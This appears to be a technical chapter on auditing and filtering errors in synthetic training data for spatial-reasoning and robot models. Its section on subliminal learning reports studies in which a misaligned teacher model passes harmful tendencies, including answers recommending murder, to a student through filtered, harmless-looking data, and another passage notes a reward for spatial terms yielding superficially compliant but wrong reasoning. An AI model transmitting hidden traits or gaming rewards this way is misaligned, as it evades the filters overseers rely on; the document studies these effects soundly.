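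*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often generated text contains errors, though in a different subject. A model judge checked 40 synthetic training answers for an advice-giving language model against outside sources and found at least one clearly false or invented claim in 11 of them (27.5%, 95% confidence interval 16% to 43%). Counting less certain errors raised the number to 16. No person confirmed the judge's verdicts. The figure also doesn't transfer directly to robot data, because the errors were of a kind one can look up, such as a wrong accreditation body, and it is harder to look up whether a wet glass will slip.

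Reasoning about positions is easier to check because the steps contain numbers. Ma and colleagues print several reasoning traces for a question about which side of a bus faces a green board. Their final model places the bus at (−3.7, 2.1, 14.7) and the board at (2.2, 3.1, 19.8), and subtracts the two correctly. It then gives the board's direction as 98 degrees from the bus's front and 8 degrees from its right side, and answers "right". Recomputing the angles from the trace's coordinates gives 125 and 18 degrees. The right side is still the closest match, so the answer is correct even though both angles are wrong. A builder who kept every trace with a correct final answer would keep this one, and a model trained on it would learn from the wrong calculations.

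Another version of the model received a reward during training for using spatial terms such as "distance" and "orientation". Its trace for the same question uses the right terms but subtracts the two positions incorrectly. The result should be (−2.22, −0.70, −3.20), but the trace gives (−1.70, 0.00, 0.99), which puts the board on the far side of the bus instead of the near side. The reward raised the average benchmark score from 54.0% to 54.6%.

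Some evidence suggests that training on final answers can make this worse. Ma and colleagues first trained their model to imitate worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts. The rewards depended on the format and the final answer, not on the numbers in between. Benchmark accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.3%, while accuracy fell from 35.5% to 31.0% on orientations and from 55.0% to 52.5% on angles. With only 300 test questions, the two falls could be due to chance, but they are in the expected direction.

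### Why random errors partly cancel

A trained model doesn't copy each wrong label. It fits a large number of examples at once, so what it learns depends on whether their errors point the same way. Write a distance label as y = t + b + e, where t is the true distance, b is an error that recurs in similar scenes, and e is a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Training with squared error moves the model's prediction towards the average label for similar inputs. If there are n such examples with independent random errors, the expected squared error of that average is

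b² + σ²/n

Averaging over 100 similar examples reduces a random error of 20 cm to about 2 cm. But if the depth model places every transparent glass 10 cm too far away, the average stays 10 cm off however many examples are added.

The same holds for answers in words. If a fifth of all "left or right" answers are wrong at random, correct answers still outnumber wrong ones four to one, and a model that learns the proportions will choose the correct one. But when a share η of the answers is flipped, the difference between the shares of correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2η, and the model needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples to learn the pattern, which is about 3 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

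Now suppose the fifth of pictures with wrong answers includes nearly every picture with a transparent object. Most answers for those pictures are then wrong, and the model learns the wrong answer. Both datasets have an error rate of 20%, but the model learns something false from only one. Separate error rates for different kinds of objects, scenes and questions are therefore much more useful than a single rate for the whole dataset.

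A generator's errors are often systematic. A depth model gives the same wrong depth each time it processes the same photograph, and it tends to make similar mistakes on similar photographs, just as the video model in the pouring example always filled the glass too slowly. As with majority-vote labels, collecting more answers from the same model doesn't remove these errors.

Even random errors don't always cancel. They average out only over many similar examples, so they don't cancel for rare situations, where the training data may contain only one or two labels, all of them wrong. A large model trained on the same data many times can also memorise individual wrong labels.

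### Experiments that vary the errors

To test the effect of random noise, Chen and colleagues built a set of questions from robot recordings made with a depth camera, which gave nearly correct distances, and then added random errors of increasing size to the answers. All objects were within about a metre.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Answers between half and twice the reference |
|---|---|
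| 0 | 59.0% |
| 0.1 | 55.8% |
| 0.2 | 61.1% |
| 0.3 | 61.1% |

The noise had no clear effect. This fits the averaging argument, but the test could easily have missed moderate harm. If the reference distance is 50 cm, any answer from 25 cm to 1 m counts as correct, and the reference itself was a person's estimate. The added noise also averaged zero, so it should cancel out. Making every distance 20% too long would have tested the other half of the argument, that errors in one direction don't cancel.

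The effect of an error in a reasoning trace depends on whether later steps build on it. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, studied this with tasks that a program can solve exactly. What they call static noise is added after the trace is complete, so a trace for 17 + 25 + 30 might give 17 + 25 as 43 but still end with the correct total of 72. With dynamic noise, the same error occurs during the calculation and carries forward, so the total becomes 73. Models fine-tuned on the traces tolerated high levels of static noise, but lower levels of dynamic noise reduced their performance much more. A robot plan that wrongly assumes the glass is upright is closer to the dynamic kind, because every later step depends on that assumption.

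The effect of unchecked data also depends on the training method. Ma and colleagues mixed their 1,200 hand-checked examples with up to 24,000 unchecked ones. When the model learned by imitating the examples, adding unchecked data kept improving it. With reinforcement learning, the best result came from the 1,200 checked examples alone.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of the model's own attempts match the label. If the label is wrong, training strengthens the faulty reasoning that happened to reach it and discourages the correct reasoning. Repetition may add to the problem. The reinforcement learning run on the checked examples made 100 passes through them, compared with 10 for imitation, so a single wrong label would be used 100 times. The experiment doesn't show what error rate is tolerable, because the unchecked examples had already been heavily filtered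 and nobody measured how many were still wrong.

The Spatial-Zero result looks worse, because label errors on about one question in eight eliminated the entire gain. Spatial-Zero rewards the model for correct answers, so this agrees with what Ma and colleagues found about reinforcement learning. The labels also came from the model itself, so their errors were probably systematic. Repeating the experiment with the same error rate but random errors would show whether reinforcement learning or the systematic errors mattered more.

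### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A person could, in principle, find every error described so far by measuring. Models can also pick up habits from data that shows no sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only outputs that consisted of numbers and punctuation, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers showed no such shift.

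Their experiment with written reasoning is closer to what robot builders do. The teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which also makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The team removed every solution with a wrong answer or any sign of bad intent, so the remaining data would have passed a filter for correct answers. A student trained on that data gave harmful answers, some recommending murder, to roughly 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the control students.

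A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then learns its trait through a small change Δ_T. The student now trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately JΔ_T, and one training step on the squared difference, with step size α, changes the student's weights by

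Δ_S = α JᵀJ Δ_T

The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = α ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change and almost always moves at least partly along it. The inputs can be anything, including lists of numbers, but both models must start from the same weights because the calculation uses the same J for both. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version and also show the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student trained on random images to match extra teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits learned to recognise digits, provided the two networks had started out the same or closely matched.

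Their language-model experiments fit this condition. Traits passed between copies of the same model but generally not between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights.

More recent work has found the condition to be less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number lists from teachers with an animal preference. They counted the students whose preference ended up stronger than every control student's, and measured how much it had grown.

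| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

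Far more students exceeded every control than chance would produce, so some transfer does occur between unrelated models. It is usually weak, although the gain was large in a few runs. A shared base therefore seems necessary only for strong, reliable transfer. The models tested were small, and the trait was harmless.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the weak transfer between different models. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that brings out a trait when added to that activity. Parts of that direction are specific to each model, so the traces it leaves in the data have less effect on a different model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models may be easier when the data cover many subjects. Household instructions and plans cover far more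 subjects than lists of numbers do.

Part of the hidden signal may lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Comparing how often words or numbers occur in data from a suspect model and a clean one might therefore catch some cases, but it would miss any signal that depends on their order or context.

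None of these experiments trained a robot policy, so the size of the risk for robots is unknown. It probably depends on what the trained model imitates. In Ouroboros-Spatial, the question writer and the solver start from identical weights, but Zhao and colleagues trained the solver only to reproduce answers that a program computed. That leaves little room for a hidden trait, but some remains because the related model still chose which examples to keep. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a method that passes on a teacher's bias just by selecting existing examples that the teacher agrees with.

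The concern is greater when a policy or planner learns to reproduce whole plans and explanations from a model fine-tuned from the same base. Using text generated by a model with a different base should reduce it. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia runs, the median gain among affected students fell from 35 percentage points to less than one when the teacher had different starting weights and data order.

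## Estimating the error rate by human inspection

A person reading the data can catch a question about a dishwasher that isn't in the picture, or a plan that pours the water before turning the glass upright, but can't spot a hidden trait. No team can check 2 billion answers, so people inspect a few hundred and the builder uses them to estimate the error rate for the whole set. If the sample comes from the finished dataset, this gives the residual error rate, which is the estimated share of the examples remaining after filtering that are wrong.

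### Deciding what counts as an error

Suppose a generated answer puts the glass 50 centimetres from the pitcher, but a tape measure gives 58. Whether that is an error depends on the tolerance, which the builder should set before anyone looks at the data. An eight-centimetre difference hardly matters when a robot is choosing which counter to drive to, but a gripper that far off will miss the glass.

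The definition also has to specify whether answers are judged against the physical world or a person's impression of it. *SpaceVista* (2025) separates the two. Annotators saw a question with a candidate answer and judged whether the answer looked acceptable. They accepted 84% of absolute distances, 81% of object sizes and 73% of manipulation plans. Those figures measure agreement with human perception, so the accepted answers may include distances that look acceptable but are wrong.

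Each example needs separate verdicts on the question, the answer and any written reason, because errors in each need different repairs. In *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), annotators reviewed 1,172 generated spatial questions, accepting 758 unchanged, correcting the answers to 245 and rejecting 169. Reporting only that 35% were faulty would leave out that most of those just needed a new answer.

A model's reasons can be wrong much more often than the answers they accompany. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from real conversations between people and an AI companion. Models wrote the reference replies and recorded a reason for each decision. When a judge model rechecked all 1,533 replies, it disagreed with 7 of them (0.46%). But about a fifth of the reasons given for where the needed information lay were wrong, which an audit of the replies alone would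 have missed.

It helps to try the written definition on a few dozen items first. Behnam and colleagues' first instructions to their auditor, which was also a model, described one type of item incorrectly and omitted another. The auditor reported major problems in 952 rows under those instructions and in 633 after the team corrected them. On another part of the data, the team at first counted every proposed change of category as a defect, which gave a defect rate of 44.1% of questions. They later decided that two competent people could reasonably choose different categories, and reported agreement on categories separately.

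### Drawing the sample

The sample has to be random, or the error rate applies only to the items inspected. In *HOLogicBench* (2026), a reviewer checked 64 model outputs that the researchers had chosen to include many errors. That is a good way to study kinds of error, but it can't show how common errors are among all the outputs.

A simple random sample may contain very few examples of an important category. If 95% of a dataset asks about left and right, 300 random questions will include only about 15 of any other kind. The usual remedy is to sample each category separately and then weight the results:

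p = Σ Wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the error rate found in category k, and Wₖ is that category's share of the whole dataset.

The weights can change the result a lot. For *CompOrca* (2026), a model labelled whether replies in a large text dataset complied with the user's request. People then checked 150 replies that the model had consistently labelled compliant and 150 that it had consistently labelled non-compliant. They agreed with 97.3% of the compliant labels and 86.7% of the non-compliant ones. The unweighted average is 92.0%, but weighting by each group's share of the dataset gives 97.2%, because only one or two per cent of the replies are non-compliant. The weighted figure is the right one for the dataset as a whole, but anyone who relies on the non-compliant labels needs the 86.7%.

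Inspecting a sample of existing examples doesn't show what the dataset is missing. *RSI-Prime* (2026) acknowledges that an audit of 400 records of research decisions could not estimate how many decisions the records had left out. Similarly, 300 pouring videos could all pass inspection even if the dataset contains no opaque mugs.

### Having two people judge each item

Two people should judge each item independently, preferably without seeing the dataset's answer. In *HOLogicBench*, the reviewer could see the original annotations, so agreement with them counts only as endorsement, not as an independent judgment. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure in which three reviewers judged 400 randomly chosen pairs of cases without seeing the model's judgments or each other's answers. They then discussed their disagreements and recorded their reasons.

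Two people can judge each item without every annotator reading the whole sample. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six annotators covered 150 items this way. Each of the 15 possible pairs of annotators shared exactly 10 items, so each person reviewed 50. This also makes an unusually strict or careless annotator easy to notice, because each person's verdicts can be compared with those of all five others.

The share of items on which two people agree can be misleadingly high. If each passes 95% of items at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them without looking at any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

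κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two annotators in *The World is Not Mono* (2026) judged 180 questions about spatial audio, 10 from each of 18 types, with the answers hidden. They agreed on whether a question was correct 90.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65, and chose the same answer 85.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. These kappas imply that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement on correctness, because the annotators judged most questions correct, and only about 20% on the choice of answer. An audit should report both raw agreement and kappa, since kappa can look poor simply because errors are rare.

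Disagreements between annotators also show how often annotators make mistakes. The two annotators here chose different answers to 27 of the 180 questions. After a further review settled the doubtful cases, only 8 of the dataset's answers still looked wrong. A single annotator would probably have counted some of their own mistakes as errors in the data.

The effect is largest when errors are rare. Let p be the true error rate, s the share of wrong items that a reviewer catches, and f the share of good items that the reviewer flags by mistake. The audit then reports

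q = ps + (1 − p)f

If 5% of the items are wrong, and inspectors flag 80% of the wrong items and 5% of the correct ones, the reported error rate is 8.75%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. A third person or a discussion should therefore settle disagreements between inspectors before anyone counts the errors.

### Calculating the interval

The textbook 95% interval for a rate is p̂ ± 1.96√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of items. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this interval on simulated data and found that, with 100 items, it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If the reviewers find no errors, the interval has zero width and implies that the data are certain to be error-free.

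Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Standard statistics software can calculate it. The size of the full dataset hardly matters, because 300 random examples give almost the same precision for ten thousand examples as for two billion.

### The GRAID and OpenSpaces audits

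Elmaaroufi and colleagues built GRAID to avoid the depth estimates that SpatialVLM relies on. It uses only the boxes drawn around objects in a picture, and it generates questions such as "Is there at least one traffic sign to the left of any truck?" To compare the results, they had people audit samples of GRAID's output and of OpenSpaces, a dataset made with a community version of SpatialVLM. remyxai's *OpenSpaces VLMs* collection lists OpenSpaces at about 10,300 rows.

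Four people checked 317 of GRAID's question-and-answer pairs. They found 7 unclear and 2 invalid questions, 12 unclear and 8 invalid answers, and 5 cases where the original driving dataset had mislabelled an object. Some pairs had more than one problem, so the total was 28 pairs, or 8.8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 6.2% to 12.5%. Counting only the 8 invalid answers would give 2.5%, with an interval of 1.3% to 4.9%. Here, the definition of an error affects the estimate at least as much as sampling variation does.

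The OpenSpaces sample had 50 images with 5 questions each. The evaluators judged 104 of the 250 questions invalid (41.6%) and 144 of the 250 answers wrong (57.6%). Therefore, at most 106 examples, fewer than half, had both a valid question and a correct answer.

The paper's abstract misreports this result. It gives 57.6% as the "human validation rate" of the existing dataset, OpenSpaces, which would mean that this share of the data was good. The body of the paper gives the count, 144 of 250, and says twice that these answers were wrong, so the body's version is the one to use. The mistake makes OpenSpaces look better than the audit found, so it doesn't favour GRAID. Elmaaroufi and colleagues' project page repeats the mistake, saying that "over 42%" of the existing data were invalid or confusing. Their later conference abstract leaves the figure out.

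The paper also reports that 25.2% of the valid questions had "hallucinated" answers, which looks wrong. No whole number out of the 146 valid questions gives 25.2%, but 63 out of 250 does. Even if every invalid question had a wrong answer, 40 of the valid questions (27%) would still have one. If the correct count is 63, the rate among valid questions was 43%. Publishing the verdict on each item would let readers settle such problems.

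### Several questions about one image

The Wilson interval for 144 out of 250 is 51% to 64%, but it assumes 250 independent items. Answers about the same image tend to be wrong together, because they share a depth map. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per image, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same image. The sample gives about as much information as n/D independent items. With 5 questions per image and ρ = 0.2, D is 1.8, so the 250 answers are equivalent to about 139 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 49% to 65%.

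| Correlation within an image | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 51–64% |
| 0.04 | 216 | 51–64% |
| 0.2 | 139 | 49–65% |
| 0.74 | 63 | 45–69% |
| 1 | 50 | 44–70% |

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, because Elmaaroufi and colleagues did not report the correlation. The values 0.04 and 0.74 are rounded correlations from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) for two benchmarks that test other skills. The first is for software tasks from the same code repository, and the second is for mathematics problems made from the same template. Taking 100 mathematics problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Spatial questions computed from one faulty depth map could have a correlation closer to 0.74 than to 0.04.

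Anyone with the 250 verdicts could estimate the correlation. A common alternative is to resample whole images instead of single questions and measure how much the result varies. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), this kind of resampling widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. Qiu found that it works poorly with very few groups because there is little to resample. It is better to avoid the problem by sampling one question from each of 250 images. This takes longer to review than five questions from each of 50 images, but it gives up to five times as much information.

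### How far to trust the comparison

The evaluators worked for the team that built the rival tool. The paper doesn't describe any attempt to hide which dataset an example came from, or report an agreement rate between evaluators. In the GRAID audit, each of the four people received a separate random sample, so there was no planned set of shared items for calculating one.

The two audits also covered different data. OpenSpaces includes questions about distances in centimetres, which GRAID avoids. The GRAID pairs came from driving images with boxes drawn by people, and the audited version left out questions about depth. The 8.8% is therefore the rate for GRAID's question rules when the boxes are mostly right. It doesn't show how often GRAID would be wrong about a kitchen counter with boxes from an object detector. The 57.6% figure applies to a community version of SpatialVLM, and Chen and colleagues'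 own data may be better or worse.

Even so, the difference is too large for chance or slightly unfair evaluators to explain. Part of it probably comes from choosing easier questions, which Elmaaroufi and colleagues also recommend. A builder who needs distances can't follow that advice and would have to measure some distances instead.

### Estimating what the audit missed

People find errors faster if a program or model first flags suspicious items. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes a search for questions on which every usable model answer was the same but differed from the answer key. The search flagged 134 of the 1,500 questions in the MMStar benchmark for people to review. These may not all have errors, and some of the unflagged questions may have errors, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the unflagged questions to estimate the error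 rate.

Behnam and colleagues inspected rows of *RealCompanion* by hand after their auditor model flagged 443 of its 1,533 rows. They confirmed a defect in half to three quarters of the flagged rows, depending on the type of row, which suggests roughly 220 to 330 real defects. They also read 119 unflagged rows and found no defects.

The team found no defects in the 119 unflagged rows it inspected, but the defect rate among all unflagged rows could still be as high as about 2.5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If a share m of the unflagged rows is defective, the chance of drawing 119 good ones is (1 − m)¹¹⁹, which falls to 5% when m is about 2.5%. There were about 1,090 unflagged rows, so the auditor could have missed up to 27 defects. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of rows inspected. The limit assumes that the team chose the 119 rows at random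 and would have recognised any defect in them.

The same method gives an error rate of about 22% for the written reasons. The auditor flagged the reasons in 25.8% of rows, and hand reading confirmed 34 of 40 flagged cases. Hand reading found no defects in 50 unflagged cases, but a sample that small can't rule out a defect rate of up to about 6% among unflagged rows, which could add about 4 percentage points to the total.

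### Tracing many errors to one fault

Reviewers should write down why each item is wrong, because many errors may have the same cause. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a programming model on generated tasks, solutions and tests. A majority vote among several models' programs set the expected answer for each test input. People audited 150 random tasks and judged 90.0% of the tasks well defined, 87.3% of the solutions correct and 87.3% of the sets of expected answers correct. The 12.7% error rate for expected answers has an interval of 8% to 19%.

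The reviewers traced 94% of the wrong expected answers to one fault. Some tasks asked for a function but didn't specify how the program should read its input and print its output, so running the programs produced empty expected answers. Wu and colleagues added a simple rule that rejects any test with this pattern. Inspecting only 150 tasks was enough to find a fault that affected about one in eight.

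By the same arithmetic, the rule should reduce the error rate from 12.7% to under 1%. But that estimate rests on about one faulty task among the roughly 130 left in the sample, so the true rate could still be around 4%. To measure it, the builder needs a new sample drawn after the repair. The same applies to GRAID, because Elmaaroufi and colleagues used their evaluators' comments to correct some of the ambiguities. The 8.8% is therefore the rate for an earlier version of the data than the published one.

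Defects that share a cause can still be hard to repair. Behnam and colleagues found defects in 51.3% of a separate set of written questions. They traced these to a late rewrite of the conversations, which changed some facts after models had written the questions. For example, a question might mention a Tuesday when the conversation now said Wednesday. Correcting the wording reduced the defect rate to 39.2%, and replacing questions that were still bad reduced it to 28.8%. Most of the remaining defects were in questions that nobody had repaired. A pipeline for robot data could produce the same kind of error if someone redraws a kitchen after a model has written questions about it.

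### What people miss in a single image

Two careful people can agree on a wrong answer. In *FlowBench* (2026), people answered questions about photographs, including what would be true after an imagined change to the scene. They correctly answered 87.2% of questions that compared objects, such as which of two is closer, and 71.3% of questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects lie within a given number of centimetres. When both participants got a question wrong, the researchers rechecked the dataset's answer, and it was right every time.

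GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% on the threshold questions. People and models answered different subsets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person checking a strong model's distances by eye might replace correct answers with wrong ones. People had even more trouble with imagined changes. On depth-order questions where the change altered the answer, they scored 54%, close to chance, and every wrong answer was the one that had been true before the change. A reviewer reading a robot's plan has a similar task, because they have to judge step four against the counter as it will be after steps one to three. Running the plan in a simulator, or sketching the scene after each step, would help.

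People also often miss errors in lighting. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* reports that people are fairly insensitive to inconsistent shadows and reflections, even when the picture contains enough information to detect them geometrically. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* reports that people are very poor at detecting edited photographs. Physically implausible edits were easier to detect in one of its experiments and harder in the other, and people who noticed an edit often couldn't locate it. Both studies used still images, so moving water might give reviewers more clues.

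*Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA* (2025) gives examples of driving questions that people often got wrong because the wording was ambiguous or the objects were far away or hard to see. Reviewers should therefore have an "unable to judge" option, and the audit should report how often they used it. Counting those items as correct would understate the error rate.

People can't judge some properties from a picture, such as the weight of a closed carton. For these properties and for exact distances, a few real measurements are more useful than many opinions. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) includes 331 questions about the sizes of objects in cluttered scenes, with answers from a tape measure. A team that photographs its own kitchens can also measure a random sample of the counters. This is usually impossible for photographs from the internet, so their error rate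 for exact distances will stay uncertain however many people inspect them.

### How large a sample a rare error needs

A sample of 300 is enough to estimate common errors, but it will probably miss one that occurs once in a thousand examples. Suppose that a few generated plans tell the robot to pour water over a plugged-in appliance. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error with rate p, reviewers need n examples, where

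n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a 95% chance of including at least one error, a sample needs about 300 examples if the error rate is 1 in 100, 3,000 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. The examples have to come from different scenes, since 3,000 plans for 100 kitchens would give much less information. If reviewers recognise the error only 70% of the time, they need about 4,300 examples instead of 3,000. A single case shows only that the error exists, and a reasonable estimate of its rate takes perhaps ten cases, which means roughly 10,000 examples at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

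Few teams can do that, but they can often narrow down where to look. Suppose 1 in 1,000 plans in a dataset is dangerous, but the dangerous plans all involve a liquid and an electrical appliance, and only 2% of plans mention both. A text search can find that 2% in seconds. Within it, 1 plan in 20 is dangerous, so a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous plan. Teams still need a separate sample from the rest of the data, because the text search will miss plans that describe the appliance in unexpected words, or that show it in the picture without mentioning it.

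If reviewers find no dangerous step in 300 random plans, 1% of all the plans could still contain one. In a dataset of a million, that would be 10,000 plans.

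## Filtering errors with programs and model judges

People can estimate the error rate by inspecting examples, but removing the errors from a dataset of millions requires an automatic filter, which may be a program, a rule or a model acting as a judge. Every filter keeps some wrong examples and discards some good ones, so the builder needs to know what fraction of the kept examples are wrong.

### What a filter leaves behind

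Let e be the share of wrong examples before filtering, r the share of wrong examples that the filter rejects, and f the share of right examples that it rejects. The residual error rate is

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose 20 of every 100 examples are wrong, and a judge rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It keeps 6 wrong and 72 right examples, so 7.7% of what remains is wrong.

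This assumes that the judge is equally good at catching every kind of error. Suppose instead that 5 of the 20 errors are ones the judge would also make, such as claiming that a robot needs two hands for anything made of glass. The judge rejects these at the same 10% rate as right answers. It keeps 4.5 of these 5 errors and 4.5 of the other 15, so the shared errors rise from a quarter of all errors to half. The residual error rate is 9 out of 81, or 11.1%.

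The same judge cannot measure this remainder. On a second pass it would approve nearly everything, because it has already approved all of it once. The number of rejections doesn't help either. Here the judge rejects 19 of every 100 examples. It would also reject 19 if the data had only 15 errors and the judge shared none of them, but the residual error rate would then be 5.6%, half as high.

### What each check rests on

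| Check | What it rests on | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program | The code and the data it reads | Crashes, wrong sums, conflicts with measured data | Faulty input data, questions that make no practical sense |
| Geometric rule | Measured or estimated positions | Wrong distances, wrong order, near ties | Faulty position estimates, anything about weight or grip |
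| Agreement between repeated answers | The generator's own knowledge | Guesses and slips | Any false belief the generator holds firmly |
| Judge from the generator's family | Knowledge it largely shares with the generator | Slips and contradictions | Beliefs the family shares |
| Judge from another family | Partly different training | Errors peculiar to the generator | Errors common to most models |

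### Programs and geometric rules

Running a program can prove a little or a lot, depending on what the program reads. Marsili and Gkixoari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, trained a language model to answer questions about photographs by writing short programs. A Python interpreter checked that each program ran, but with dummy functions in place of the tools that find objects and measure depth. This check catches a misspelled variable but not a program that uses a sink's width where the question needs its height, a mistake that one of their models made. A correct program can also receive bad input. The object detector in their system mistook baseball caps for helmets, an error that correct code can't fix. The programs in Ouroboros-Spatial avoid this problem because they read a 3D scan.

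For ordinary photographs, measuring on an estimated depth map seems to work better than asking a vision-language model. *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3DCueBench, 800 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera or to a third object. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly with the two options in both orders. Reading the distances off a depth model's output scored 90.9%, while seven open vision-language models scored between 48.6% and 77.9%. But if the generator used the same depth model to write the answers, as a pipeline like SpatialVLM's might, the check would repeat the generator's errors and accept the wrong answers.

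Geometric rules also need a margin, because which of two objects is nearer can depend on whether one measures to an object's centre or to its surface. Yang and colleagues found that three reasonable definitions of depth agreed on only 44.7% of the closest comparisons in one of their sources. Discarding near ties, as Spatial-Zero does, removes questions that have no definite answer.

A rule of this kind can confirm that the glass is to the left of the pitcher, but someone would have to write separate rules to check whether the wet glass will slip or whether pouring over a toaster is a good idea.

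### Agreement between repeated answers

When a model doesn't know an answer, it often guesses differently each time, so a builder can keep only the answers that stay the same. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that varied from those that repeated every time. They then measured how often a detector based on agreement rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeated.

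Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. Checking for agreement will therefore catch a smaller share of errors as generators improve.

A better version changes the question in a way that has a known effect on the answer. If the glass is to the left of the pitcher in a photograph, it is to the right in the mirror image. A model that answers "left" for both pictures must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing the true answer. Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, mirrored, cropped and recoloured pictures, swapped the names of objects and reversed relations such as "left of". They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, for giving consistent answers. Its accuracy on indoor photographs rose from 63.4% to 76.8%, compared with 79.6% for training on true labels.

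They also trained on all four of their question types together and deliberately flipped some of the labels:

| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True labels | 86.5% |
| Labels, 10% flipped | 84.1% |
| Consistency, no labels | 83.8% |
| Labels, 20% flipped | 82.6% |
| Labels, 40% flipped | 76.4% |

So a builder whose labels are wrong one time in five might do better without them. This result is much better than the collapse in *SpatialEvo*, where a model trained on its own majority votes. One likely reason is that the rule that a mirror swaps left and right comes from outside the model, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

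Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that always confuses left with right gives opposite answers for a picture and its mirror image, just as it should. More realistically, a model might assume that whichever object is lower in the picture is nearer. Mirroring, cropping, recolouring and renaming don't change which object is lower, so this model would pass all of these tests. But it would be wrong about a lamp high on a wall that is closer than the cabinet below it. A model could easily learn this shortcut because it usually works. Yang and colleagues found that it gives the right answer to 85.3% of the depth questions in CV-Bench-3D, a common benchmark.

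### Judges from the generator's own family

Li, Sun and colleagues found that judges favoured text models trained on the judges' own output. Vision-language judges show a similar bias. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models caption 4,500 photographs and score one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. Even after the team adjusted for some models writing better captions and some judges giving higher scores overall, all 12 favoured their own captions, and LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own caption much higher than the other judges did, although part of the caption described something that wasn't in the picture.

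*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the judges' bias. The judges were probably responding to the content or wording of the answers.

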